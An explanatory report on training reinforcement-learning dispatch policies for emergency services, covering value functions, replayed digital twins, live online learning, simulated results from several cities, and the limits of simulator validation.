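# Training reinforcement-learning dispatch systems for emergency services: digital twins and live online learning

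## What does a learning dispatch system decide, and how can it be trained?

An emergency dispatch system chooses which ambulance, fire engine or police patrol goes to each call, and where free units wait for the next one. In most services, people make these choices with the help of software and a few fixed rules. With reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns to make them by trying decisions, receiving a numerical score for each result (the reward) and gradually shifting towards decisions that score well. The agent can try decisions in a simulation of the service that operators update as new data come in, often called a digital twin, or in the live service, where its decisions affect real emergencies.

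### Two decisions and the next caller

Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento (2026), in *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty*, describe how dispatchers usually handle an emergency call. The dispatcher asks scripted questions that branch with the caller's answers and sorts the emergency into one of 30 to 40 complaint types, whose subtypes determine the urgency and the kind of crew needed. The dispatcher then chooses which unit to send, or holds a less urgent call in a queue when few units are free, in case a more urgent one comes in.

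The system must make a repositioning decision when a crew finishes with a patient. It can send the ambulance straight to a waiting call or to a station, and the choice of station determines which neighbourhood has an ambulance nearby for a while. In a static scheme, each ambulance returns to its own base. The scoping review *Dynamic ambulance relocation* covers the alternative, in which the dispatch centre sends the ambulance to a temporary post.

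Most ambulance services send the closest idle unit, according to *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services* (Zahorka, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a review of 183 publications from 2010 to 2024. This rule is quick to apply and easy to defend. If all crews have the same skills, no other choice is better for the current caller, but the rule can be worse for the next one. Researchers proved it sub-optimal as early as 1972, according to *Multi-criteria assignment problems for optimising the emergency medical services (EMS)*. *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning* (Hua and Zaman, 2020) traces the study of optimal dispatch to Carter and colleagues, who derived an exact solution for a service with two units in 1972. No such formula exists for three or more units.

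Two units are enough to see the problem. Suppose unit 1 is 4 minutes from a new call and unit 2 is 6 minutes away. A second call will arrive while the first crew is still busy. It comes from zone A with probability 0.8 and otherwise from zone B. Unit 1 stands in A and unit 2 in B, and whichever unit stays behind needs 4 minutes to reach a call in its own zone and 14 to reach one in the other. The expected minutes over both calls are:

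$$\text{send unit 1: } 4 + (0.8 \times 14 + 0.2 \times 4) = 4 + 12 = 16$$

$$\text{send unit 2: } 6 + (0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 14) = 6 + 6 = 12$$

Sending the nearer ambulance saves the first caller 2 minutes but makes the second caller wait 6 minutes longer on average. If the demand forecast put zone A's share of calls below 0.6, sending the nearer ambulance would be the right choice.

The first caller waits longer under this arrangement, and whether that is acceptable depends on their condition. Policies that look ahead still tend to send the nearest suitable ambulance to the most urgent patients. *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors* computed a policy that passed over that ambulance for very few patients classed as high-risk. Distance mattered less for low-risk patients, and the policy could hold units back when responding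 to them.

It is harder to say how much the nearest-unit rule loses overall. *An Analytical Approach for Dispatch Operations of Emergency Medical Services* summarises a Dutch model by Jagtenberg and colleagues, in which the share of late arrivals under that rule was about 2.7 times the share under the best possible policy. But that policy was computed with every call known in advance, which no dispatcher can match, so the figure is an upper limit on the gain, and the achievable gain is probably much smaller.

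Looking ahead does not require learning, either. Guigues and colleagues describe a score called preparedness, which Andersson and Värbrand proposed in 2007. Each zone's score is a weighted sum of the available ambulances, with less weight for longer drives, divided by the zone's demand. The most urgent calls still get the nearest unit. For other calls, the dispatcher considers every unit that can arrive within a time limit and sends the one whose departure least reduces the lowest zone score. A learned policy therefore has to beat rules like this, as well as the nearest-unit rule, to justify its added complexity.

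### States, actions, rewards and values

Researchers usually model dispatch as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard parts of this model, and Hua and Zaman apply them to ambulances.

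The state is the situation when a decision falls due. In Hua and Zaman's model it consists of the location of the new call and a list of which units are free and which are busy. The action is the choice of a free unit. The reward is minus the response time, so that a faster arrival scores higher. A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state; "send the nearest free unit" is one, and a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers can be another. Finally, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later calls count. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted reward, J(π):

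$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\right]$$

Decision numbers start at 0, and T is the number of decisions. Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows decision t, and Sₜ, used in the equations below, is the state at that decision. E is the average over the random calls that could arrive under policy π. When γ is 0, only the present call counts, so sending the nearest unit is always best. In the two-ambulance example, the discounted total is 4 + 12γ minutes for sending unit 1 and 6 + 6γ minutes for sending unit 2, so holding unit 1 back is better when γ exceeds one third.

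The value function gives the expected discounted reward from a state onwards under a given policy. It obeys a recursive equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$v_{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_{\pi}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\right]$$

The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Hua and Zaman simplify the decision by assigning values to the fleet as it stands just after a dispatch, before the location of the next call is known. For each free unit, the system adds the unit's travel time to the expected future cost of the fleet that would remain, then sends the unit with the smallest total. In the example above, sending unit 1 takes 4 minutes and leaves a fleet with a future cost of 12, for a total of 16. Sending unit 2 takes 6 minutes and leaves a fleet with a future cost of 6, for a total of 12, so the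 system sends unit 2.

For a service with 20 ambulances and 100 zones, the shortcut also reduces the problem from about 105 million combinations of call location and fleet status to about a million fleet statuses. Hua and Zaman also simplify the problem by assuming that all units are identical and respond from their bases, and that a neighbouring service takes any call that arrives when every unit is busy. Nobody can compute the values exactly once the model includes traffic, crew skills and the positions of moving vehicles.

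So the agent estimates them from experience. One common method, temporal difference learning, corrects an estimate a little after each outcome:

$$v(S_t) \leftarrow v(S_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(S_{t+1}) - v(S_t)\right]$$

The step size α controls how far one outcome can move the estimate. Suppose the agent believes that leaving only unit 2 free will cost 10 minutes on the next call. The call comes from zone A and takes 14. With a step size of 0.1 and nothing after that call to account for, the estimate rises to 10.4. Over many calls it comes to hover around the true figure of 12. (Older ambulance research often did much the same under the name approximate dynamic programming; Wu and colleagues treat the two labels as near-synonyms.)

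The agent learns to maximise its reward, and response time is an imperfect measure of how patients fare. Hua and Zaman minimise the mean response time per call instead of a discounted sum, because they consider a mean easier to interpret. But a minute still counts the same for a sprained ankle as for a cardiac arrest. Guigues and colleagues give the example of a basic ambulance 10 minutes away and an advanced one 20 minutes away. Either may be the better choice, depending on the emergency, and for many conditions it is not yet well understood how speed and skills relate to outcome. An agent rewarded only for short response times will send the basic ambulance unless another rule prevents it.

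### Three ways of training

The simplest arrangement is to train a policy once, usually in a simulation, and then freeze it. The frozen policy's decisions still depend on the current state, such as which units are free, but its rule for turning states into decisions stays the same.

Periodic retraining also keeps the policy fixed in service, but replaces it at intervals. Operators feed recent calls and travel times into a digital twin, the agent trains there, and the new version takes over once it has passed whatever tests the service sets. Live online learning instead changes the policy, or the value estimates behind it, while the policy is in service, using the outcomes of its own decisions. The ride-hailing companies Lyft and DiDi have used learning of this kind to match drivers with passengers.

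In the ambulance literature, online optimisation means that the software recalculates its advice whenever a call arrives or a vehicle becomes free, as Zahorka and colleagues explain. The word "online" causes confusion because software can do this without learning anything.

The three arrangements respond differently to a change in demand. Suppose zone A's share of calls in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The expected time is now 13 minutes if unit 1 is sent and 15 if unit 2 is sent, so the nearest unit, unit 1, has become the better choice. The frozen policy keeps sending unit 2 until somebody notices. A retrained policy keeps sending unit 2 until its next update, then switches to unit 1, provided the new call records have reached the twin.

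The live learner has a less obvious problem. As the results of sending unit 2 worsen, it raises its estimate for that choice from 12 to 15. Its estimate for sending unit 1 is still 16, because it has not tried that lately, so it keeps sending unit 2 even though the figure for unit 1 is now 13. To discover this, it must occasionally send the unit that looks worse, which is called exploration. An agent that keeps a model of the service, including a count of calls by zone, could work out the new figure without a trial. Wu and colleagues call such methods model-based, and call methods that learn directly from outcomes model-free. But the model-based agent depends on its model being right, which is also the weak point of training in a twin.

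Simulations called "twins" differ in how they connect to the real service, and are commonly distinguished by the direction in which data flow. A digital model has no automatic link, so analysts load past calls by hand. A digital shadow receives data from the service automatically but does not control the service. A digital twin in the strict sense also sends back decisions that change what the vehicles on the road do. Many authors use "twin" more loosely, for any simulation of a particular service that is kept up to date with current data.

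*AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025), a survey of 22 studies that use twins to train AI, treats the return link from the twin to the physical system as a large part of the attraction. When the simulator lacks valid data on some question, the twin can run an experiment on the physical system to collect them. That is sensible for many machines, but in an ambulance service it would mean sending the second-nearest crew to a real patient to see how long it takes, which is live exploration. The safety case for training in a twin therefore depends mostly on the one-way flow of data from the service into the twin, where the agent makes its mistakes on simulated callers. But simulators leave things out, and a trained agent has to cope with the difference between the simulated and the real world, which Liu and David call the "reality gap".

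A working example from Northern Italy falls between these categories. Zahorka and colleagues describe a decision support system by Da Ros and colleagues (2024) in which a simulator serves as a twin of a whole region's ambulance operations. Dispatchers see suggested changes, can simulate their effects and then decide for themselves, so the link from the twin back to real operations runs through a person. The suggestions come from a search algorithm that compares candidate solutions, not from an agent that learns from rewards.

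### What emergency centres use now

Emergency centres now use AI mostly for language tasks. In December 2026, Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* on 740 emergency communications professionals and found that 42% of 911 centres, the US emergency call centres, were using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centres that were only evaluating a tool as well as those that depended on one. The respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human staff. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* summarises an earlier survey in which adoption was limited even among centres that already had AI. One in four of them used it for live transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants.

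Named centres fit the same pattern. A March 2025 list from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, presents AI as a decision-support tool for staff. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant processes up to 40% of calls on the administrative lines. Nashville transcribes calls as they happen, and Hamilton County, Tennessee, alerts supervisors when certain keywords come up. WKNO's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) also describes short-staffed centres that pass non-emergency calls to AI. The entry on CISA's list closest to dispatch is a training aid that can learn from past incidents and suggest response options.

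Dubai's police have a platform that goes further, which Ali (2026) saw demonstrated live and describes in *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time*. It recommends routes and waiting positions for patrols and suggests when a neighbouring unit should cover for a busy one, which are almost exactly the dispatch and repositioning decisions. The platform draws on about five years of operational data, but Ali attributes its advice to geographical analysis in Esri's mapping software. Human operators use that advice to deploy the patrols.

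None of these sources documents an emergency service running a dispatch policy trained by reinforcement learning, and a search up to December 2026 found no such case. Wu and colleagues list nine learning and simulation studies in emergency medical services from 2010 to 2023, two of them about traffic lights, and report no deployment for any. In Zahorka and colleagues' review, 23 of the 109 case studies that used data from real services mentioned some form of implementation, most often handing the results to policymakers and practitioners.

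A learned dispatch policy could already be in use somewhere even though none was found, because services do not always announce what they run. According to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026), for example, Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years before that report. For now, the evidence on emergencies comes from simulations and recorded calls. The evidence on live learning comes mainly from ride-hailing and building cooling, where a bad trial delays a passenger by some minutes or wastes some of a building owner's electricity.

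## What have learned policies achieved in simulated emergency services?

In simulations, learned policies usually bring ambulances to callers sooner than the nearest-unit rule does. Published reductions in mean response time range from about 2% to about 30%, but most come from comparisons with simple rules. In a Nashville comparison between a learned policy and a strong planner, the difference was 5 to 13 seconds.

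### Early experiments

Hua and Zaman reported in 2020 that their temporal difference policy beat the nearest-unit rule in numerical experiments. An earlier team had tried every possible policy in a simulation, which takes a very long time once there are more than four units.

Allen, Pearn and Monks (2021), in *Developing an OpenAI Gym-compatible framework and simulation environment*, released an open simulator for other researchers to test their own agents. Its invented map has one hospital at the centre, 25 evenly spaced waiting points, and three, six or nine ambulances that drive in straight lines at 60 km/h. The nearest free ambulance always takes the call, and the agent decides only where each ambulance waits after delivering a patient. The agent's reward is minus the square of the response time, so one 20-minute response carries the same penalty as four 10-minute responses.

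The nine agents tested were all variants of deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each possible decision. Each agent trained on 50 simulated years and was then tested on 30 more. All nine beat random ambulance placement, but that was the only baseline, and no real service would use it.

The agents also tended to get worse when trained for too long, so the researchers kept the best version of each. They saw this decline as an obstacle to using such agents in real services, and suggested either retraining them periodically in a digital twin that replays recorded calls or making them stable enough to learn live. Building such twins was already the project's long-term goal.

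### Learning from hindsight in San Francisco

Some of the largest recent gains come from imitating decisions computed in hindsight rather than from trial and error. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, used San Francisco's 911 medical calls from October 2023. They computed the dispatch and repositioning decisions that would have given the lowest total response time if every call in a period had been known in advance. They then trained a program to imitate those decisions using only what a dispatcher could have known at the time, such as how many ambulances were idle near a station and how many calls had recently come from the area.

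The program gives a score to every possible pairing of an ambulance with a call or a waiting place. A matching algorithm then picks the feasible decision with the highest total score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} \theta^{\top} y$$

Here x is the state of the service, 𝒴(x) is the set of feasible decisions, θ is the list of scores, and y is a list of ones and zeros that marks the chosen pairings. Training reduces the difference between the highest total and the total for the hindsight decision, y′:

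$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} \theta^{\top} y - \theta^{\top} y'$$

Suppose two ambulances are free when a call comes in. The program scores unit 1 at 5 and unit 2 at 3, but the hindsight solution sends unit 2. The loss is 5 − 3 = 2, and training adjusts the program so that unit 2 scores higher relative to unit 1 in similar situations. Scoring every unit at zero would also bring the loss to zero. To prevent this, the researchers add random noise to the scores during training.

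A policy trained to imitate perfect solutions sees no examples of how to recover from a mistake, so its own mistakes can lead it into situations unlike any in its training. To address this, Rautenstrauß and Schiffer took 80 of their 250 training examples from situations that ordinary, imperfect rules had produced, and computed the best decision from there. A more thorough method repeatedly retrains the policy on the situations its own decisions lead to. In one setting, this raised the gain from 13.0% to 13.9% but took 171 hours instead of 21.

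The researchers trained on one week of calls, used a second week for tuning and tested on the next two. Both of their baselines send the nearest idle ambulance to each call. They differ in what happens afterwards: one returns the ambulance to a fixed base, and the other sends it to the nearest station. The learned policies reduced the mean response time as follows:

| Ambulances and time of day | Reduction against fixed bases | Reduction against nearest station |
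|---|---|---|
| 25, midnight to 6 a.m. | 13% | 8% |
| 25, noon to 6 p.m. | 7% | 2.5% |
| 50, best result | up to 19% | up to 28% |

In the study, the learned policies achieved a reduction of up to 30%, but the largest gains were over the weaker of the two rules. With 50 ambulances, fixed bases were the stronger rule, and the learned policies improved on them by at most 19%.

Much of the advantage came from where the ambulances waited. Both simple rules concentrated them in busy districts, leaving long drives to calls in the west and south of the city, and the learned policy shortened those drives. The fixed bases came from a standard coverage model, but the comparison included no hand-made rule that repositions ambulances according to current coverage. Such a rule might have achieved part of the same improvement.

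### Stronger baselines

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing* (Sivagnanam, Pettet and colleagues, 2024) uses a more demanding baseline, a planner published two years earlier that simulates many possible futures before each decision. The simulation takes about 3 minutes, which is a long time in a city where the average response takes about 4.8 minutes.

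Nashville has 26 ambulances and 36 depots, which allow roughly 10³³ arrangements. The method divides the city into regions to make the problem manageable. The nearest free ambulance always answers a call. An agent in each region then decides where the remaining ambulances should wait, based on how soon each could reach each depot and how many calls to expect nearby. A higher-level agent moves ambulances between regions when expected demand changes. Its reward combines the regional agents' estimates of future response times, weighted by each region's call rate, because each actual response time depends on what happened in a single region and is therefore a poor guide for training this agent.

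On ten test sequences of about 1,900 calls each, the learned policy's response times were on average 5 seconds shorter than the planner's with five regions and 13 seconds shorter with seven, or roughly 2% and 4%. Computing time improved more, falling from 3 minutes to 0.22 seconds per decision. In Seattle, the learned policy shortened response times by 10 seconds, but the researchers had to assume a fleet size and used the city's public records of traffic collisions in place of ambulance calls.

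Other learned policies did much worse in the same simulator. A reinforcement-learning method from 2019 had response times about 50% longer, even after Sivagnanam and colleagues adapted it to work region by region. When they trained their own method on the whole city as a single region, response times were 66 seconds longer. The design of the learning method therefore affected response times far more than the choice between the best learned policy and the planner.

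Hand-made rules have improved too. Using data from Rio de Janeiro, Guigues and colleagues compared a new preparedness rule with nine published policies, none trained by reinforcement learning. The rule uses a table, computed in advance, of how well each station could serve future calls with different numbers of basic and advanced ambulances. Each decision is based on both the current response and the effect on those future calls. The researchers scored the policies by counting each minute four times as heavily for urgent calls and adding a penalty for a poorly matched crew. By that measure, the new rule did best in most settings. Preparing the table took about four days for 16 ambulances, but each decision then took a few milliseconds, so a service does not need a learned policy to get fast decisions.

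Neither the Rio study nor the San Francisco study compares a learned policy with a modern preparedness rule, which a service would need to choose between the two approaches. *Dynamic penalty-based dispatching decision-making for improved emergency response in urban environments* (2025) comes closer, on a toy map with 12 zones and three ambulances. Its hand-made rule adds a penalty to each ambulance's travel time. The penalty rises with the demand around the ambulance and falls with the number of other free units that could cover that demand. The rule still sends the nearest unit to urgent calls.

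For those urgent calls, the nearest-unit rule kept the share of responses over 4 minutes below 25% in 65% of the simulated runs. The hand-made rule and Q-learning, which estimates the value of every decision in every state, each did so in about 80% of runs. The researchers left Q-learning out of their larger simulations because there were too many states to learn.

Their best-known result, from a simulation of Manhattan with 100 ambulances, therefore came from the hand-made rule and is not evidence for learning. With that rule, the mean response time for urgent calls stayed under 6 minutes in 90% of runs, compared with 75% for the nearest-unit rule. There were only 25 runs, so the difference is about four runs.

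A dispatch system can also learn one part of a decision instead of the whole policy. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system for cardiac arrests in Hong Kong that learns travel times from records of past ambulance trips. The system sends a second ambulance only when an optimistic estimate of the gap between the two routes exceeds a threshold. In simulations using historical cardiac arrest records, it achieved a better balance between response time and the number of ambulances used than baselines built on fixed regions or Google data.

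### When the simulator supplies the answer

*OPTIC-ER* (Tonwe, 2025) reports an agent that chose the optimal facility in every solvable test case. The simulation covers medical, fire, security and transport emergencies in Rivers State, Nigeria, with 184 facilities that could respond. "Optimal" means the suitable facility with the shortest travel time in the simulation's table, which lists times from every incident to every facility, computed at a constant speed.

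The agent receives those times as input, together with a figure for how much slower each facility is than the best one. Its reward is:

$$r = 1 - \alpha\,(t - t^{*})$$

Here t is the travel time from the chosen facility, t* is the shortest available time, and α sets the penalty for each extra minute. If three facilities are 12, 9 and 20 minutes away, the agent's input includes rescaled versions of their gaps from the shortest time, which are 3, 0 and 11 minutes. The agent earns the full reward by choosing the facility with a gap of 0, so a simple rule that always picks the smallest gap would also score 100%.

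The optimality rate therefore measures how often the network finds the smallest number in its input. A standard neural network did so in only 2.5% of cases, so the network's design mattered. Choosing the nearest facility was optimal in 63% of cases, which suggests good travel-time data are valuable in this region. But a dispatcher with the same table could look up the fastest facility without any learning.

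Only 197 of the 500 new test incidents were solvable, and the percentages match a total of 197. The other 303 presumably had no suitable facility within reach on the simulated roads, since Tonwe found disconnected stretches of road in the map data. The paper also reports a reduction of over 35% in response times, but it compares this with the nearest-facility rule's 63% success rate instead of a response time.

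The simulation also leaves out the main difficulty of dispatch, which is that sending help to one caller can delay it for the next. It gives every facility unlimited capacity and treats each incident as a separate problem.

### When ambulances are scarce

In San Francisco, planning ahead helped least when ambulances were scarce. With 25 ambulances on a busy afternoon, each was occupied about 57% of the time, and the learned policy's lead over the better simple rule fell to 2.5%. With the city's actual fleet of 50, each was occupied about 28% of the time and the gains were larger. This is probably because a policy can only choose among free ambulances, and a stretched service has few of them. The new rule in Rio also did relatively poorly with small fleets.

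A larger percentage reduction does not necessarily save more minutes, because response times tend to be shorter when more ambulances are free. In Rio, costs fell as the fleet grew and then levelled off.

Simple models can also perform poorly with larger fleets. With 50 ambulances in San Francisco, a linear model trained on the mixed set of examples did 8% worse than fixed bases and 4% worse than the nearest-station rule. Limited data also hurt performance. At weekends, policies trained only on weekend calls did up to 9.45 percentage points worse than policies trained on the whole week.

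### Training and testing in the same simulator

A test on new calls can show whether a policy has merely memorised old ones. It cannot reveal errors in the travel times if the same assumptions produced them in training and in testing, as they did in these four studies:

| Study | Test calls | Travel times in training and testing | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | New random calls on the same invented map | Straight lines at 60 km/h | Random placement |
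| Sivagnanam and colleagues, Nashville | New samples from the same historical pattern | Road network, varying by hour and day | Planner that simulates possible futures |
| Rautenstrauß and Schiffer | Real calls from later weeks | Straight lines at 30 km/h | Nearest unit, with fixed bases or nearest station |
| Tonwe | New synthetic incidents | Road network at constant speed | Nearest facility |

The San Francisco study has the best test of demand, because its test calls are real and come from after the training period. But demand is unlikely to change much over two weeks in the same month. The study also leaves out turnout time, the delay before a crew sets off, which makes its percentage reductions larger. Cutting a response from 5 minutes to 4 is a 20% reduction. With a minute of turnout time included, the same cut is from 6 minutes to 5, or 17%.

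Sivagnanam and colleagues tested how their agents coped with wrong information by adding random errors of up to about 20% to the call forecasts and travel times the agents received. Response times rose only slightly. The simulated calls and journeys still followed the original model, however, so the test covered inaccurate inputs but not changes in the city's actual calls or travel times. Guigues and colleagues ran their comparison twice, once with straight-line travel and once on Rio's streets. Their rule still performed better in most cases, so its advantage is less likely to depend on one travel model.

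Simulated crews also follow every instruction, whereas a real dispatcher may override the advice. These studies measure response times or costs derived from them, so they cannot show whether more patients would survive. Small gains are especially hard to interpret because a modest error in the simulator could outweigh them. For example, the 5-second lead in Nashville comes from a model in which every crew spends exactly 20 minutes at the scene.

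## How does an agent train in a replayed digital twin, and how is it updated?

To train the agent, operators load a past day's calls into a simulation of the service. The agent chooses which units to send, and the simulation calculates when they would have arrived. After many simulated days, the operators release a frozen policy, and they repeat the process as new records come in. No published account describes an emergency service that runs this whole loop, but fire and ambulance services have several of the parts, and a power company in eastern China has built something close to it.

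### Building the simulator from records

Analysts build the digital twin from dispatch logs, vehicle-tracking data and hospital records. The dispatch log gives each call's time, place and complaint, the unit that went, and when that unit set off, arrived, left the scene, reached a hospital and became free. Vehicle-tracking data show where each unit was when the call came in, and hospital records show how long crews waited to hand over patients. Analysts use these data to estimate how often calls come from each area, how long journeys take, how long crews spend with patients, and how dispatchers and crews behave in practice.

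Legemaate, van den Bogaert and colleagues (2025), in *fireSCore, a Framework for Incident Risk Evaluation, Simulation, Coverage Optimization*, describe how Amsterdam's fire service does this. A program called a data broker collects live data from the dispatch centre and passes them on, so that other software does not slow the dispatch system with repeated requests. An optional simulator creates incidents at random, at rates forecast from past records, and builds each response time from three parts:

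$$T = D + U + \varepsilon M$$

D is the delay before the alarm goes out, U is the time the crew takes to leave the station, M is the journey time estimated by route-planning software, and ε is a random factor for delays on the road. With a one-minute delay, a two-minute turnout, a five-minute route and a factor of 1.2, the engine arrives after 9 minutes. The researchers fit the delay and turnout times by station and type of incident. The station matters in Amsterdam because some have full-time crews on the premises, while others rely on part-time firefighters, who may have to come in from home or work.

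The fire service uses the simulator to compare sites for new stations, staffing patterns and dispatch rules. By default the simulator sends the unit with the shortest expected journey. Researchers can replace this rule with another, and could use a learned policy, although Legemaate and colleagues do not describe one.

### What replay keeps and what it must simulate

Replay trains the agent on recorded incidents, whereas Amsterdam's simulator generates its own. The agent therefore faces real rush hours, storms and clusters of accidents that a random generator might miss. This works because the choice of ambulance for one caller mostly doesn't affect whether other people call for help.

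Almost everything after a call depends on which unit the agent sends. Suppose the log shows that at 10:00 a dispatcher sent unit 7, which arrived in 8 minutes and was free again at 10:50. In the replay, the agent sends unit 3 instead. The recorded 8 minutes apply only to unit 7's journey, so the simulation has to estimate a travel time for unit 3. When the next call comes in at 10:20, unit 7 is free in the replay, although in the log it was busy and unit 9 took the call. If the agent sends unit 7, the simulation can't use unit 9's recorded travel time either. After a few calls, the simulated fleet is in different places from the real one, so the recorded vehicle positions no longer apply.

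| Part of the day | Where it comes from in a replay |
|---|---|
| Time, place and complaint of each call | The record |
| Weather, road closures, hospital crowding from other patients | The record, if the service kept it |
| Journey time | Simulated for whichever unit the agent sends |
| Time at the scene | Simulated, or copied from the record if a similar crew attends |
| Wait at the hospital | Simulated, because it depends on where earlier ambulances went |
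| Units free for the next call | Follows from all of the above |

Even the calls depend partly on the dispatcher. Someone who has waited too long may ring again, and the log then contains a second call that a faster response would have prevented. Analysts need to remove such calls or model them.

Studies differ in how much of the historical record they replay. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* replays the locations of past cardiac arrests on part of Hong Kong Island but takes journey times from Google's route service. In ride-hailing, *ProfiLLM* (2026) replays five days of orders and driver availability in each city. It then simulates whether the driver accepts and whether the passenger or driver cancels. Failed orders go back into the queue for up to 180 seconds.

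### The training loop

A replay processes a queue of events in time order. Ong, Kulpanowski and colleagues (2022), in *OpenEMS*, describe an open-source simulator of this type that they built with the ambulance service of Austin, Texas. The queue starts with all the calls. The simulator repeatedly takes the earliest event and adds the one that follows from it, so a call leads to a departure, an arrival at the scene, a journey to hospital and finally a free ambulance.

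OpenEMS always sends the closest ambulance. To train an agent, a program would instead stop at each new call and each newly free unit and ask for a decision:

```
fit models of demand, travel, scene time and crew behaviour
check the simulator against recorded response times

repeat for many training days:
    choose a recorded day and a starting position for the fleet
    while events remain in the queue:
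        take the earliest event
        if a call needs a unit, or a unit needs a post:
            the agent decides
        simulate what follows and add new events to the queue
        give the agent its reward and adjust its policy

test the policy on days kept out of training
if it passes, freeze it and release it
collect new records, then start again from the top
```

A service may have only a few years of usable records, with perhaps one severe flood among them. The agent can replay the same day many times and make different decisions, but the calls stay the same, so it may learn the peculiarities of those days. *Integrated Order Dispatching and Routing for Last-Mile Pickup via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a similar shortage of data in parcel collection. For each round of training, its simulator draws couriers from past snapshots, along with the parcels they were carrying,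 and replays the orders that came in next. An ambulance twin could likewise combine one day's calls with fleet positions from another.

Operators can also change the simulator's settings from run to run so that the agent learns to cope with a range of conditions. In a dispatch twin, journeys might be 10% slower in one run and 20% faster in the next. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes this technique, called domain randomisation, with examples from other fields. OpenAI, for instance, trained a robotic hand in simulation on objects of varying size, mass and friction, and the policy then worked on the physical hand. Liu and David warn that artificial noise rarely captures the full complexity of real operations.

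### Checking the twin against the past

Operators can test a twin by replaying dispatchers' past decisions. Since the same units go to the same calls, the simulated response times should match the recorded ones. Ong and colleagues did this for Austin's service, which has 37 full-time ambulances and handles about 338 calls a day.

Their first version divided the area into a grid, treated each call as if it came from the centre of its cell, and took journey times from OpenStreetMap. Over batches of 1,000 calls, the average error was 186 seconds, give or take 70. The map times were too long, partly because ambulances with lights and sirens can get past traffic. An earlier study estimated that this saves them 105 seconds on average.

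The researchers then removed the highest and lowest 1% of recorded times and fitted a formula that converts map times into ambulance times. The average error fell to 2.4 seconds, give or take 35 seconds.

That result is good as an average over many journeys, but the twin still predicted single journeys poorly. The formula explained only about 15% of the variation in recorded times (an r² of 0.147), probably because so much depended on traffic and other things missing from the map. It also pulled predictions towards the middle. If two journeys take 6 and 14 minutes and the twin predicts 10 for both, the average error is zero, but an agent choosing between those two ambulances has no reason to prefer the faster one. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the correction blurs extreme events and makes it harder to count calls that miss a 10-minute target.

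Their simulated batches also varied much less than the real ones. Mean response times varied by about 27 seconds from batch to batch in the recorded data, but by about 2 seconds in the simulation under the best ambulance placement they found. An agent trained in such a twin would get little practice with bad weeks.

The same study estimates that better placement would cut Austin's mean response time by 88 seconds, from 7.7 to 6.2 minutes. But the 7.7 minutes comes from records and the 6.2 from the simulator, so any remaining error in the simulator affects the estimated gain. Simulating both the old and new placements would have been fairer, because many of the errors would have cancelled out.

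Amsterdam's fire service looks at the spread of response times as well as the average. Legemaate and colleagues chart recorded and simulated times for urgent building fires over ten years, and experts from the service review the simulator's behaviour. However, Legemaate and colleagues do not quantify the error, and their data exclude responses longer than 20 minutes, which are among those a service would most want to prevent.

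Comparing a new policy with an old one also requires an accurate model of the old one. Dispatchers use their own judgement, but simulations commonly assume that they send the closest idle ambulance. In *Improving Ambulance Dispatching with Machine Learning and Simulation*, Theeuwes, van Houtum and Zhang (2021) trained a decision tree (a series of branching questions that sorts cases) on past dispatches from one Dutch region to learn how dispatchers there chose ambulances. They then used the findings to refine the closest-ambulance rule in their simulation.

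Against that baseline, they tested two additions, redispatching and re-evaluation, which let dispatchers revisit earlier assignments. The share of highly urgent calls reached on time rose by 0.77 percentage points, which the researchers equate to seven extra ambulance shifts a week. If dispatchers already use their judgement to avoid some mistakes of the closest-ambulance rule, comparing a new policy with the plain rule would overstate what the policy adds.

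The most convincing way to check a twin is to predict the result of a live trial and then run the trial. *ProfiLLM* compares its ride-hailing simulator with a 14-day live test. The simulator correctly predicted which measures would improve but exaggerated the gains, an error that the paper describes as typical of replay simulators in ride-hailing. A twin with the same fault could still help a service choose between two very different policies, but it could not confirm a gain of a few seconds like the one in Nashville.

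### New York's digital shadow

Researchers at the University of Southern California and Columbia University are working with New York's fire department to build a simulation of the city's emergency medical system. Bathurst (2025), in *Every Second Counts*, calls it a digital shadow because it mainly runs simulations offline, whereas a full twin would adapt its policies in real time. The team is trying to add live data, such as traffic conditions, and to run thousands of scenarios that show how slow roads, surges in calls and crowded hospitals affect one another. The fire department could then test new policies in the simulation before deciding whether to use them.

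Audrey Olivier, one of the project's leaders, points out that the records used in every replay reflect the policies in force when the service made them. If dispatchers have rarely sent ambulances across a certain bridge, the log contains few crossings, and an agent that starts using the bridge relies on a guess about how long it takes to cross. Olivier's team is developing models that estimate how uncertain such guesses are. It also simulates rare events, such as extremely long waits, because a policy that improves the average can still make them worse.

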